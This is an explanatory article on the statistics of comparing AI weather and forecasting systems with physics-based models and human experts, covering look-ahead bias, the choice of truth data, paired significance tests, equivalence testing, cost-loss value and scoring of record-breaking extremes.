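Estimates of its size differ somewhat. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) estimates it at about six hours of lead time, meaning that the model forecasts as well as if it had started six hours later. In *HealDA* (2026), Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues found a benefit of three to six hours for another machine learning model, FourCastNet 3. For GraphCast, the effect on root mean squared error was up to 5%. Gupta and colleagues equate a gain of 24 hours with a decade of conventional model development, so six hours would equal about two and a half years of it.

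There are several ways to remove the advantage:

- **Start at other hours.** At 06 and 18 UTC, ERA5 looks only three hours ahead, like the operational analysis. *GraphCast* (2022) used these starts, and also chose target times at which both truth datasets looked equally far ahead. But HRES runs from these hours are short, and their analyses go through fewer rounds of data assimilation, the blending of observations with earlier forecasts.
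- **Give the physics-based model the same start.** ECMWF has run ten-day hindcasts from ERA5, which *WeatherBench 2* includes as a like-for-like reference. They use an older, coarser version of the model than the one ECMWF was running in the test year.
- **Start the machine learning model from the operational analysis.** Gneiting and colleagues consider it cleanest to start every model from one analysis and use that analysis as truth. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert and colleagues did this for four models with 708 starting times in 2022, a year outside all the training data.

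The third design is the closest to what a weather service would actually do, and it needs no adjustment for look-ahead.

Comparisons between models and people have to account for when each forecast becomes available. The NHC's official forecast for 12 UTC comes out at 15 UTC, but the 12 UTC run of the main American global model isn't ready until about 16 UTC. The NHC therefore takes the model's 06 UTC run and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength at 12 UTC. It compares the official forecast with this "early" version, which the forecasters could have seen before they had to decide.

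This procedure equalizes timing but doesn't make the two sets of forecasts independent. The NHC first used AI models in its real-time operations in the 2025 season, so its official forecasts partly reflect what people can do with AI guidance.

### Backtests and live tests

A backtest uses events whose outcomes were already known when the test was run. It requires few resources and can cover thousands of cases, but the outcomes can influence the forecasts in several ways.

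| Test | What keeps the outcomes out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Only the developer's care | The system may have trained on the outcomes or used later observations |
| Backtest with a strict data cutoff | Every input predates the moment when the forecast was due | Developers may keep the version that did best on the test period |
| Live test, registered in advance | Forecasters submit time-stamped forecasts before the events | Cases accumulate slowly, deliveries fail and versions change midway |

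An information cutoff has to cover everything the system uses, including its training data and the starting state of each forecast. For the *WeatherBench 2* test on 2020, Google trained GraphCast only on data through 2019. But the test had no cutoff for the starting state, which came from ERA5 and used observations made after the forecast would have been due.

Even with a complete cutoff on training data, a model can be fitted to the test year through selection. Wessel, Gupta, Biegert and their colleagues all tested on data from 2022, so a developer who now releases whichever version does best on that year has used the test data to choose it. Language models can also pick up outcomes from training text or a web search.

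A live test rules out all of these. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's hurricane model slightly outperformed the NHC's official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it was again ahead of all other publicly available track models through September 6, 2026. Leading for a second season is better evidence than a larger lead in a backtest, but one Atlantic season is still a small sample, since the NHC issued only 240 forecasts there in 2025.

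Testers should register the score, the reference and the rule for missing cases along with the forecasts. If they choose these after the results are in, they can pick the combination that favors one side.

### The choice of truth

Testers of weather models usually treat an analysis as the truth, and many studies score each system against its own analysis. GraphCast's developers scored their model against ERA5, but scored HRES against HRES-fc0, a dataset made from the starting fields of later HRES forecasts. HRES would have had an error against ERA5 even at hour zero, because its starting fields differ from ERA5.

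This solves that problem but makes the scores incomparable, because they are measured against different truths. A forecast that always gives the climatological average gets a perfect score if the "truth" is also the climatological average. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this effect with HealDA, their AI system for producing analyses directly from observations. HealDA's humidity fields are smoother than ERA5's. When HealDA replaced ERA5 as the truth, the humidity scores of the same forecasts improved by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. The scores of ECMWF's ensemble improved too, although its forecasts hadn't changed. The scores for large-scale pressure patterns barely changed.

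Scoring every system against the same analysis makes the scores comparable but can still favor the system trained on that analysis. For example, two equally good systems might each have a mean squared error of 1 against their own training analysis, with the two analyses differing by a constant 1°C. If the first system's analysis is used as truth, the first system scores 1 and the second scores 1 + 1² = 2. Using the second system's analysis reverses the result. At a longer lead time, when the squared error has grown to 9, the scores are 9 and 10. The choice of truth therefore matters most for short forecasts and for variables on which the analyses disagree, such as temperature near the ground.

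Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ERA5. For surface temperature, the ranking depended on whether ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis served as truth. For surface pressure and wind, it was generally the same with either analysis. They used the potential CRPS, which ignores any constant offset at a given place, so the two analyses must also differ in ways that vary from day to day.

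*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about record-breaking weather, found a much larger effect. It compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. All four had a better CRPS for temperature with ERA5 as the truth, but three of the four scored much worse than ECMWF's ensemble at 48 hours with HRES-fc0 as the truth.

| AI ensemble | Data it learned from | Temperature CRPS relative to ECMWF's ensemble, HRES-fc0 as truth |
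|---|---|---|
| U-Cast | ERA5 | 43% higher (worse) |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ERA5 | 58% higher (worse) |
| GenCast-mini | ERA5 | 61% higher (worse) |
| WeatherNext 2 | ERA5, then HRES-fc0 | 31% lower (better) |

WeatherNext 2 also starts its forecasts from HRES-fc0, while the other three start from ERA5. This pattern would be expected if each system does best against the data it uses, but Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that their test doesn't isolate this cause. WeatherNext 2 also had more recent training data and a different design. HRES-fc0 differs slightly from ECMWF's official analysis, which includes an extra step for surface data. The differences are mostly in surface temperature.

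Neither dataset is clearly the right choice of truth here. The same U-Cast forecasts could support the headline "AI beats physics" or "physics beats AI." WeatherNext 2's lead is more convincing because it holds against both datasets.

The choice of truth doesn't always matter much. In their work on a weighted potential CRPS for extremes, Biegert and colleagues repeated their comparison with the operational analysis in place of ERA5, and the results were broadly consistent. Testers can check whether the choice matters by running the comparison against both datasets. If the ranking reverses, they need observations to settle it.

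### Station observations and their errors

Station temperature readings do not depend on any weather model, so scoring forecasts against them helps check results that might come from a system's familiarity with one analysis. Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0 as their main truth and confirmed against station observations that the AI ensembles were better at forecasting heat extremes.

Scoring forecasts against an analysis instead of station observations can also make every model look more accurate. *MAUSAM* (2025) scored machine learning models on the South Asian monsoon against several datasets, including 458 Indian weather stations. Errors were consistently highest against the stations, and for forecasts 15 days ahead they were about twice the errors against ERA5. In tropical cyclones, ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds, as Chalumeau and colleagues note, so a model could match it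 perfectly and still forecast storms that are too weak.

Stations have their own drawbacks. They are dense in some countries and almost absent over oceans, and a thermometer in a valley doesn't measure the average temperature of a grid square many kilometres wide. Weather centres also feed many station reports into their analyses. To keep the test independent, Gupta and colleagues checked their short forecasts against observations made in the six hours after the last data used in the starting analysis.

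The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says that testers usually ignore observation errors, and can safely do so when these are much smaller than the forecast errors. If observation errors are random and unrelated to the forecasts, they raise every system's mean squared error by their variance. Two systems with true mean squared errors of 1 and 2 score 2 and 3 when the observation error has a variance of 1. The ranking stays the same, but the better system's skill against the other falls from 50% to 33%. Using an analysis as the truth is riskier, because a forecast from the same model can share its errors and so look better than it is.

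For probability forecasts, observation errors can reverse the ranking. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, analyse the case of normally distributed errors. If a forecast has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the outcome is y, its logarithmic score is, apart from a constant,

log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

where lower is better. Suppose the best possible forecast of the true temperature has the right mean and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the thermometer's error also has a standard deviation of 1°C. A rival forecast has the same mean but is too uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.4°C.

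| Forecast | Expected score, true temperature | Expected score, thermometer | Expected score, thermometer with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1.0°C (correct) | **0.50** | 1.00 | **0.50** |
| Standard deviation 1.4°C (too wide) | 0.59 | **0.85** | 0.59 |

The thermometer's readings vary more than the temperature does, so the forecast that is too wide gets a better score. The correction in the last column, which Christopher Ferro proposed in 2017, subtracts the variance of the observation error from (y − μ)². It restores the right ranking on average, but only if testers know that variance. Naveau and Bessac derive an alternative that has the same average and less random variation, but it requires a model of how the true temperature varies.

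### Answer keys, graders and contaminated questions

Tests of AI on exams, medical cases or programming tasks raise the same issues. A crashed run, a refused question or a task that an expert abandons counts as a missing forecast. METR's task times, for example, leave out failed human attempts. The AI and the humans should also have the same documents, tools and chances to retry, or the report should at least state the differences.

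In a test of an AI system, the answer key serves as the truth, as the analysis does in forecast verification. If a key to 100 questions has five wrong answers, someone who knows the subject perfectly scores 95. A system that scores 98 must have reproduced at least three of the errors, perhaps because it learned from the same source as whoever wrote the key. A weather model can gain a similar advantage when it is scored against a dataset it was trained on. Testers can guard against this by having specialists recheck the questions on which strong contestants disagree with the key.

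For essays, diagnoses and other open-ended work, a grader's judgment serves as the truth. The same graders should mark the AI and human work without knowing which is which, and a second grader can re-mark a sample to show how large the grading errors are. An AI grader may favor answers that resemble its own, so its errors may not be independent of the errors in the work it grades.

A contaminated question is one whose answer was in the system's training data, which turns that part of the test into a backtest without a cutoff. Suppose a system can correctly answer 60% of questions it hasn't memorized, but has memorized the answers to 20 questions in a set of 100. It scores 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 and appears to beat experts who score 65. On the 80 clean questions it gets 60%, and the experts may well be ahead. Testers can write new questions after the training cutoff or drop the contaminated ones.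 If they drop questions, they have to rescore the experts on the remaining 80, because questions old enough to have leaked may also be easier or harder for people than the rest.

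## Testing whether a difference is real and whether it matters

Even a fair comparison can pick the wrong winner by luck, because scores would differ somewhat with another season or another set of questions. A statistical test estimates how much of a lead luck could explain. Determining whether the lead matters to anyone requires a separate calculation.

### Comparing case by case

An expert's scores and an AI system's scores tend to rise and fall together because some cases, such as a surprise frost, are hard for both. The difference between the two scores therefore varies much less than either score does.

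Suppose each side's Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.2 from case to case, and the two sides' scores have a correlation of 0.875. The variance of the difference is

0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.875 × 0.2² = 0.01

so its standard deviation is 0.1. A tester who treated the two sets of scores as unrelated would leave out the last term on the left and get a variance of 0.08. That tester would need eight times as many cases for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, since it needs no new data. Ignoring it has a predictable effect. According to *Comparing Forecast Skill*, tests that don't account for shared cases are biased toward finding no difference.

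### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard paired test for forecasts comes from economics. Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, designed it to work with almost any score, and with errors that are correlated over time or between the two forecasters. The tester subtracts one side's score from the other's in each case, averages the differences, and divides that average by its standard error:

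DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here d̄ is the average difference over n cases, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ₁, γ₂ and so on are the covariances between differences one case apart, two cases apart, etc. If the cases are independent, only γ₀ remains. If one side's good days tend to follow one another, the covariances are positive and V is larger.

When the two sides are equally good and n is large, DM falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the two sides were equally good. In Brooks and Doswell's Oklahoma City data, the experts led by 0.24°F over 590 days. If the days were independent, that lead is significant at the 5% level as long as the standard deviation of the daily differences was below about 3°F. A standard deviation that small seems likely, since both sides drew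 on the same model output.

Small samples need a correction. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation up to 12 months ahead, multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where h is the number of steps ahead. With 30 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor is 0.62, so a statistic of 2.5 shrinks to about 1.5 and is no longer significant.

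### How many cases are enough

Suppose an AI system's true Brier score is 0.01 better than the experts', and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. The number of independent cases a tester needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 / 0.01)² = 7.84 × 100 = 784

The 1.96 limits the false positive rate to 5%, and the 0.84 provides 80% power, meaning that the test will detect the difference four times out of five. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases.

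With 100 cases, the same test would have about 17% power. Any significant result would also overstate the difference, because the observed difference has to reach 0.0196, nearly twice the true size, to count as significant. TasteVal, with eight tasks, could detect only large differences, such as the factor of 2.3 in computing that it found.

Miller applies the formula to question-and-answer tests and concludes that they should contain at least 1,000 questions. His example gives 969 for a difference of three percentage points, but he miscalculates the paired variance as 1/9. The variances and correlation of 0.5 he assumes give 1/12, and therefore about 727 questions. His advice still seems reasonable, since 727 assumes a single clean answer per question.

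A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers reduces that part of the noise. In Miller's set-up, with the slip corrected, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference on 198 questions from about 13 percentage points to 7. Further repeats help little because they don't add new questions. Experts can rarely answer the same question afresh, so averaging mostly reduces noise in the AI's scores.

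### Cases that aren't independent

A single surprise can decide ten questions about one election, so they are not ten independent tests. If four such cases provide as much information as one independent case, the example requires 3,136 cases instead of 784.

Miller measured a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but a formula that allows for shared passages gave 1.34, which makes the variance about nine times as large. Testers often miss this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

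In weather forecasting, the dependence is mainly between nearby days. A blocked weather pattern can give one model an advantage for a week. Suppose the correlation between one day's score difference and the next day's is 0.6, between differences two days apart 0.36, and so on. Over a long series, the variance of the average difference is (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 times what it would be if the days were independent, so four days provide about as much information about the average as one independent day.

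Long forecasts add another source of dependence between errors. Five-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday both span Wednesday to Friday, so an unexpected storm on Thursday can spoil both. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) states that the errors of ideal forecasts k steps ahead are independent if they are k or more steps apart. Errors in real forecasts can stay dependent for longer because weather patterns persist, so Wessel and colleagues allowed for four extra days of dependence in their Diebold-Mariano tests of heat forecasts.

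*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that, even with these adjustments, the test loses power as dependence grows. Beyond a certain point it has no power at all, and it also rejects equal accuracy when the two sides are equally accurate.

### The block permutation test

Gneiting and colleagues accounted for dependence with a method that needs no formula for the variance. Their two forecasts a day for 2020 gave 732 score differences for each place, variable and lead time. They assumed that forecasts k days ahead depend on each other when they are fewer than 2k forecasts apart.

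1. Cut the 732 differences, in order, into blocks of 2k. At a lead of five days, each block has 10 forecasts and there are 73 full blocks, with two forecasts left over.
2. Give each block a random plus or minus sign. A minus sign swaps the two models' scores throughout the block.
3. Calculate the overall difference for the new series, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times.
4. Find where the real difference ranks among the 1,000 artificial ones. If only 20 of them favor model A as strongly, the one-sided p-value is about 0.02.

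If neither model is better, swapping their names shouldn't matter, so the artificial series made by swapping them show how large a difference chance alone can produce. Swapping whole blocks of days keeps neighboring days together, which preserves most of the dependence between them.

Suppose, for example, that model A leads by 3, 2 and 1 points in three of four blocks and trails by 1 in the fourth, for a total lead of 5. There are 16 ways to assign signs to these four differences, and three of them give A a total lead of 5 or more, so the p-value is 3/16, or about 0.19. Even if A had led in all four blocks, the p-value would have been 1/16. At a forecast lead time of ten days, a year has only about 37 blocks.

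Gneiting and colleagues ran the test at each of 29,040 grid points. For surface pressure and wind, the results supported GraphCast over Pangu-Weather and Pangu-Weather over HRES. For temperature, the differences involving HRES were not significant at very many points.

Those 29,040 results are not independent either, because neighboring points have much the same weather. Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each day's scores over all 351,848 land points before testing, which left one difference per day, or at most 365 in a year. They resampled blocks of five consecutive days to calculate confidence intervals, and their conclusions also held with blocks of one and ten days.

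Weather models supply far more data than most tests of experts, but small improvements in their forecasts can still be hard to detect. In *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, Geer (2015) calculated that with 60 forecasts, a change in the quality of ECMWF's five-day forecast has to exceed about 1% to be statistically significant. Many useful improvements are smaller than 0.5%, and detecting them would take at least 240 forecasts.

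### Testing many systems at once

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference. In 20 such tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A weather centre soon faces this problem because one experiment produces scores for many variables, regions and lead times. Geer put the chance of a false positive across three experiments at roughly one in two.

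Several corrections limit the chance of even one false positive across m tests. The Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 0.05/m. The Šidák correction, which Geer recommends, is almost the same. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false positives but limits their expected share of all positive results to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, where m is the number of tests, and treats that result and all those ranked before it as significant.

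Suppose five AI systems each appear to beat the experts, with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30.

| Method | Thresholds, in order | Systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for all | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 3 |
| Holm | 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.05 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 0.01 for all | 1 |

The stricter methods suit a claim that one named system is superhuman. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for promising systems, where a few mistakes do little harm. With either approach, m must count every comparison the tester ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluating language models, therefore corrects across all pairs of models, not just those a user might want to report.

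Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, complains that most meteorologists test each grid point separately without correcting for multiple tests. On a map of 29,040 points with no real differences, about 1,450 would be significant at the 5% level. These points would probably cluster, so they would look like a region where one model is better.

Correcting for multiple testing affects some studies much more than others. Wessel and colleagues ran 420 comparisons with the raw ECMWF ensemble and rejected equal performance in all of them, even after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 forecasters of world events against market prices, and no forecaster's win remained significant after correction.

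### "Not significantly worse" is not parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values in the tests of equal accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.41. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but they may be just as compatible with a gap large enough to matter.

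If failing to find a difference counted as parity, the easiest way for a developer to claim parity would be to run a small test. If the AI's true score in the earlier example is 0.01 worse than the experts', a test with 100 cases would miss the difference about 83% of the time, compared with 20% for a test with 784 cases.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests must then rule out both that the AI is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

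With a margin of 0.01 and a paired standard deviation of 0.1, three tests might come out as follows. A positive difference means the AI is worse.

| Independent cases | Observed difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | −0.014 to 0.018 | Undecided |
| 1,600 | 0.002 | −0.002 to 0.006 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.005 | AI worse, but by less than the margin |

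With 100 cases, the interval is wider than the range the margin allows, so no result could establish equivalence. If the two sides are truly equal, the test needs about 856 cases for 80% power, slightly more than the 784 needed to detect a difference of 0.01. A developer who only wants to show that the AI is not meaningfully worse can drop the upper test, which reduces the requirement from 856 cases to about 618.

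Developers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one wide enough to get the result they want. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its margins in advance. It also runs a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If the test finds a difference, the procedure has a fault.

### What a forecast is worth to its users

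The last row of the table shows a difference that is real but too small to matter by the tester's margin. To choose that margin, the tester needs some idea of how people use the forecasts.

Averages can also hide the kind of risk a user takes on. Suppose one AI system's Brier score is 0.02 better than the experts' on 99 of 100 cases and 0.98 worse on the other. A second system ties with the experts on 99 cases and is 1.00 better on the other. Both lead by 0.01 on average, and their score differences from the experts have the same variance, so they get the same Diebold-Mariano statistic if the cases are independent. The test treats large gains and large losses symmetrically, as *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out, but a hospital or a flood agency would not.

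Meteorologists have a simple model for decisions of this kind, the cost-loss model. A fruit grower can pay a cost C to protect a crop from frost for one night. If frost comes and the crop is unprotected, the grower loses L. Without a forecast, the better policy is to protect every night or never, whichever is cheaper on average. Relative value is the share of the possible saving that a forecast delivers:

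V = (expense without forecast − expense with forecast) / (expense without forecast − expense with perfect forecast)

V is a skill score that measures money instead of error and uses climatology as the reference. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research writes it in terms of C/L, because C and L affect V only through their ratio.

Suppose frost comes on 10% of nights. System A has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, and system B has 0.5 and 0.05. Over 1,000 nights with 100 frosts, A gives 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms, and misses 20 frosts. B gives 50 correct warnings and 45 false alarms, and misses 50 frosts. The loss from an unprotected frost is $1,000.

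| | Protection costs $100 (C/L = 0.1) | Protection costs $500 (C/L = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Perfect forecast | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| System A | 260 × $100 + 20 × $1,000 = $46,000 | 260 × $500 + 20 × $1,000 = $150,000 |
| System B | 95 × $100 + 50 × $1,000 = $59,500 | 95 × $500 + 50 × $1,000 = $97,500 |
| Relative value of A | **0.60** | −1.00 |
| Relative value of B | 0.45 | **0.05** |

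A is the better system when protection is cheap. When protection is expensive, A's false alarms cost so much that the grower would be better off ignoring it, while B is still slightly useful. The ranking changes at a cost-loss ratio of about 0.18. B has the higher accuracy (90.5% to 80%), but A has the higher Peirce score (0.60 to 0.45). The Peirce score equals the relative value for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the event rate, so it is the right score for that user but can mislead others.

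The two systems may be almost equally good at telling frosty nights from frost-free ones. If each system's measure of the evidence for frost is normally distributed, with the same spread on both kinds of night, the rates imply that the two distributions lie 1.68 standard deviations apart for A and 1.64 for B. The main difference would then be that A issues warnings on weaker evidence. If both systems published well-calibrated probabilities, each grower could protect their crop whenever the probability exceeded C/L, and most of the difference between the systems would disappear. The working group therefore advises calculating the value of a probability forecast at every warning threshold and keeping the best value for each user.

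Expert forecasters often choose their threshold for forecasting an event with particular users in mind. The working group gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event can be serious enough to justify deliberate overforecasting. If an AI system beats those forecasters on squared error, they may not have been trying to minimize it.

The model leaves out, among other things, that protection rarely prevents the whole loss and that people may stop responding after many false alarms. Using it still requires the tester to say whose decision the forecast is for.

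### Whether the loser still adds something

Comparing scores shows whether the AI or the expert forecasts better, but people can use both forecasts. The encompassing test checks whether combining the expert's forecast with the AI's improves on the AI's alone. One forecast encompasses another if the other adds no information to it.

For forecasts of a quantity, the tester fits a regression that predicts the outcome from both forecasts. As *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) explains, the AI's forecast encompasses the expert's if the AI's coefficient is one and the expert's is zero. For yes-or-no events, the regression can use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) used this method for forecasts of U.S. recessions and found that the benchmark forecasts added nothing to its new ones.

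Suppose the AI's mean squared error is 1 and the expert's is 2. Neither is biased, and their errors have a covariance of 0.5. A forecast with 75% of the weight on the AI and 25% on the expert has a mean squared error of

0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 2 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

The expert has twice the AI's error, yet including the expert reduces the error by 12.5%. An expert who is less accurate on average can therefore still improve the forecast by making different mistakes from the AI. In this example, the expert would add nothing if the covariance were 1, as it would be if the expert copied the AI's forecast and added random changes.

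The benefit of adding the expert's forecast also depends on the weights. A simple average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of exactly 1, no better than the AI alone. Testers have to estimate the weights from earlier cases, and small samples give poor estimates. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) calls the encompassing coefficient too noisy to rank forecasters. A coefficient that isn't significantly different from zero also doesn't prove that the expert is redundant, just as a non-significant difference doesn't prove parity.

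*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods for combining expert forecasts, found no studies that compared experts alone, statistical models alone and the two combined. A test of an AI system can provide all three kinds of forecast with little extra work if the experts forecast before they see the AI's answer and again afterwards.

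## Scoring forecasts of record-breaking weather

Machine learning weather models are trained on about 40 years of past weather, which raises doubts about how well they forecast weather more extreme than any in those years. Several research groups tested this in 2026 and reached conflicting conclusions, although they used many of the same models and often the same archive of forecasts.

### The case against the AI models

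*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another machine learning model, FuXi. For every land location outside Antarctica and every calendar month, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 for 1979–2017, the training period for most of the models. A later value beyond one of these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A heatwave that covers many neighboring grid cells for several days counts many times, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

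The three AI models mostly had lower root mean squared error than HRES over all cases in 2020, but HRES had lower error than all of them for record-breaking weather alone at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and when Zhang and colleagues kept only each month's largest record at each location.

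The AI models also consistently underestimated how extreme the records were, with forecasts that were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors depended much less on the margin. Zhang and colleagues thought this was because neural networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations still apply beyond the old record. They expected AI ensembles to have similar errors, because these learn from the same data.

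Zhang and colleagues knew that picking cases by their outcome can mislead, so they added two checks. One used precision, the share of forecast records that actually occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, so that a cautious model could forecast more records. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for every type of record and every lead time, and the results for the other two models were similar.

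The other check kept only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The main objection to this study is that its headline result comes only from cases in which a record occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma* named this problem, in which always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy if people judge forecasters only after disasters. The paper's examples include the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 after a trial over their failure to warn the public, and the Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

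Suppose the record at some place is 39°C, and the same weather map has come up on 100 days. The temperature peaked at 34°C on 10 of those days, 36°C on 20, 38°C on 40, 40°C on 20 and 42°C on 10. The average is 38°C, so forecasting 38°C gives the lowest mean squared error. A rival always forecasts 41°C.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all 100 days | Mean squared error, 30 record days |
|---|---|---|
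| Always 38°C | **4.8** | 8.0 |
| Always 41°C | 13.8 | **1.0** |

On the record days, the ideal forecast is too low by 2.7°C on average, and on the 10 days that reached 42°C it is too low by 4°C. These errors occur because the temperature on those days turned out higher than anyone could have expected, not because the forecaster made a mistake. The rival looks excellent on the record days, but it also forecast 70 records that never happened.

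Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that when outcomes are selected for being high, even an ideal forecast of the mean is too low on average. They also prove that, for any given forecast situation, raising the cutoff either increases this shortfall or leaves it unchanged. The soft ceiling that Zhang and colleagues describe could therefore appear in the forecasts of a model that extrapolates well.

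*Forecaster's Dilemma* simulated 10,000 cases in which one forecaster added 2.5 standard deviations to every ideal forecast. This forecaster's mean squared error was higher than the ideal forecaster's overall (6.96 against 0.67) but lower on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

Nobody biased HRES like this. Its overall error was close to the AI models', which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence that it wasn't simply exaggerating. But HRES can benefit from the selection of cases without exaggerating, because its forecasts aren't damped. Suppose HRES's forecasts and an AI model's both have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, and all values are normally distributed. Suppose also that HRES's forecasts vary as much as the weather does, while the AI's are damped to 80% of that, which minimizes squared error.

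| | HRES | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all cases | 0.40 | **0.36** |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3 standard deviations above normal | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| Mean squared error in those cases | **0.72** | 1.40 |

The AI wins overall and HRES wins on the extremes, although neither knows more than the other.

The dilemma less easily explains why Zhang and colleagues found that HRES had its largest advantage on temperature a day or two ahead. Temperature is most predictable at those lead times, and the dilemma is weak when the weather is highly predictable. In the simulations, the ideal forecaster came first even on extreme outcomes once the signal was strong enough.

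Another check covers only cases where both models forecast a record. Selecting cases by the forecast is sound, because the outcomes that follow an ideal forecast of 38°C should average 38°C. An ideal average forecast that used all the available information could do worse than HRES on this check only by chance. GraphCast did worse, so its forecasts must have fallen short of that ideal, at least when measured against HRES-fc0, the dataset used as truth, which comes from HRES's own starting fields. In a similar check by Van Velthoven and colleagues, with a coarser grid and another version of GraphCast, HRES had smaller errors on heat records when measured against HRES-fc0, but GraphCast had smaller errors when measured against ERA5.

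### Threshold-weighted scores

Threshold-weighted scores emphasize extremes without dropping any cases. The tester fixes a threshold from past data, such as the old record, and the score then measures only what the forecast implied about values beyond it. For probability forecasts of high values, the threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, taken over x above the threshold t

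This is the ordinary CRPS without the part of the integral below the threshold.

Suppose the record is 39°C, and a forecaster gives a 20% chance of 41°C and an 80% chance of no record. If no record occurs, the score is 0.2² × 2 = 0.08, where 2 is the distance from 39 to 41. If the temperature reaches 41°C, the score is 0.8² × 2 = 1.28. If these probabilities are correct, the expected score is 0.32. A rival who is certain of 41°C would score a perfect 0 on the record days but 2 on all the others, for an expected score of 1.6. The rival would score better only if the tester excluded the days without records.

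Single-number forecasts have a similar score, the threshold-weighted squared error. Let x be the forecast and y the outcome, both in degrees above the record.

| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit: both above the record | (x − y)² |
| Miss: only the outcome above | y² |
| False alarm: only the forecast above | x² − 2xy |
| Neither above | 0 |

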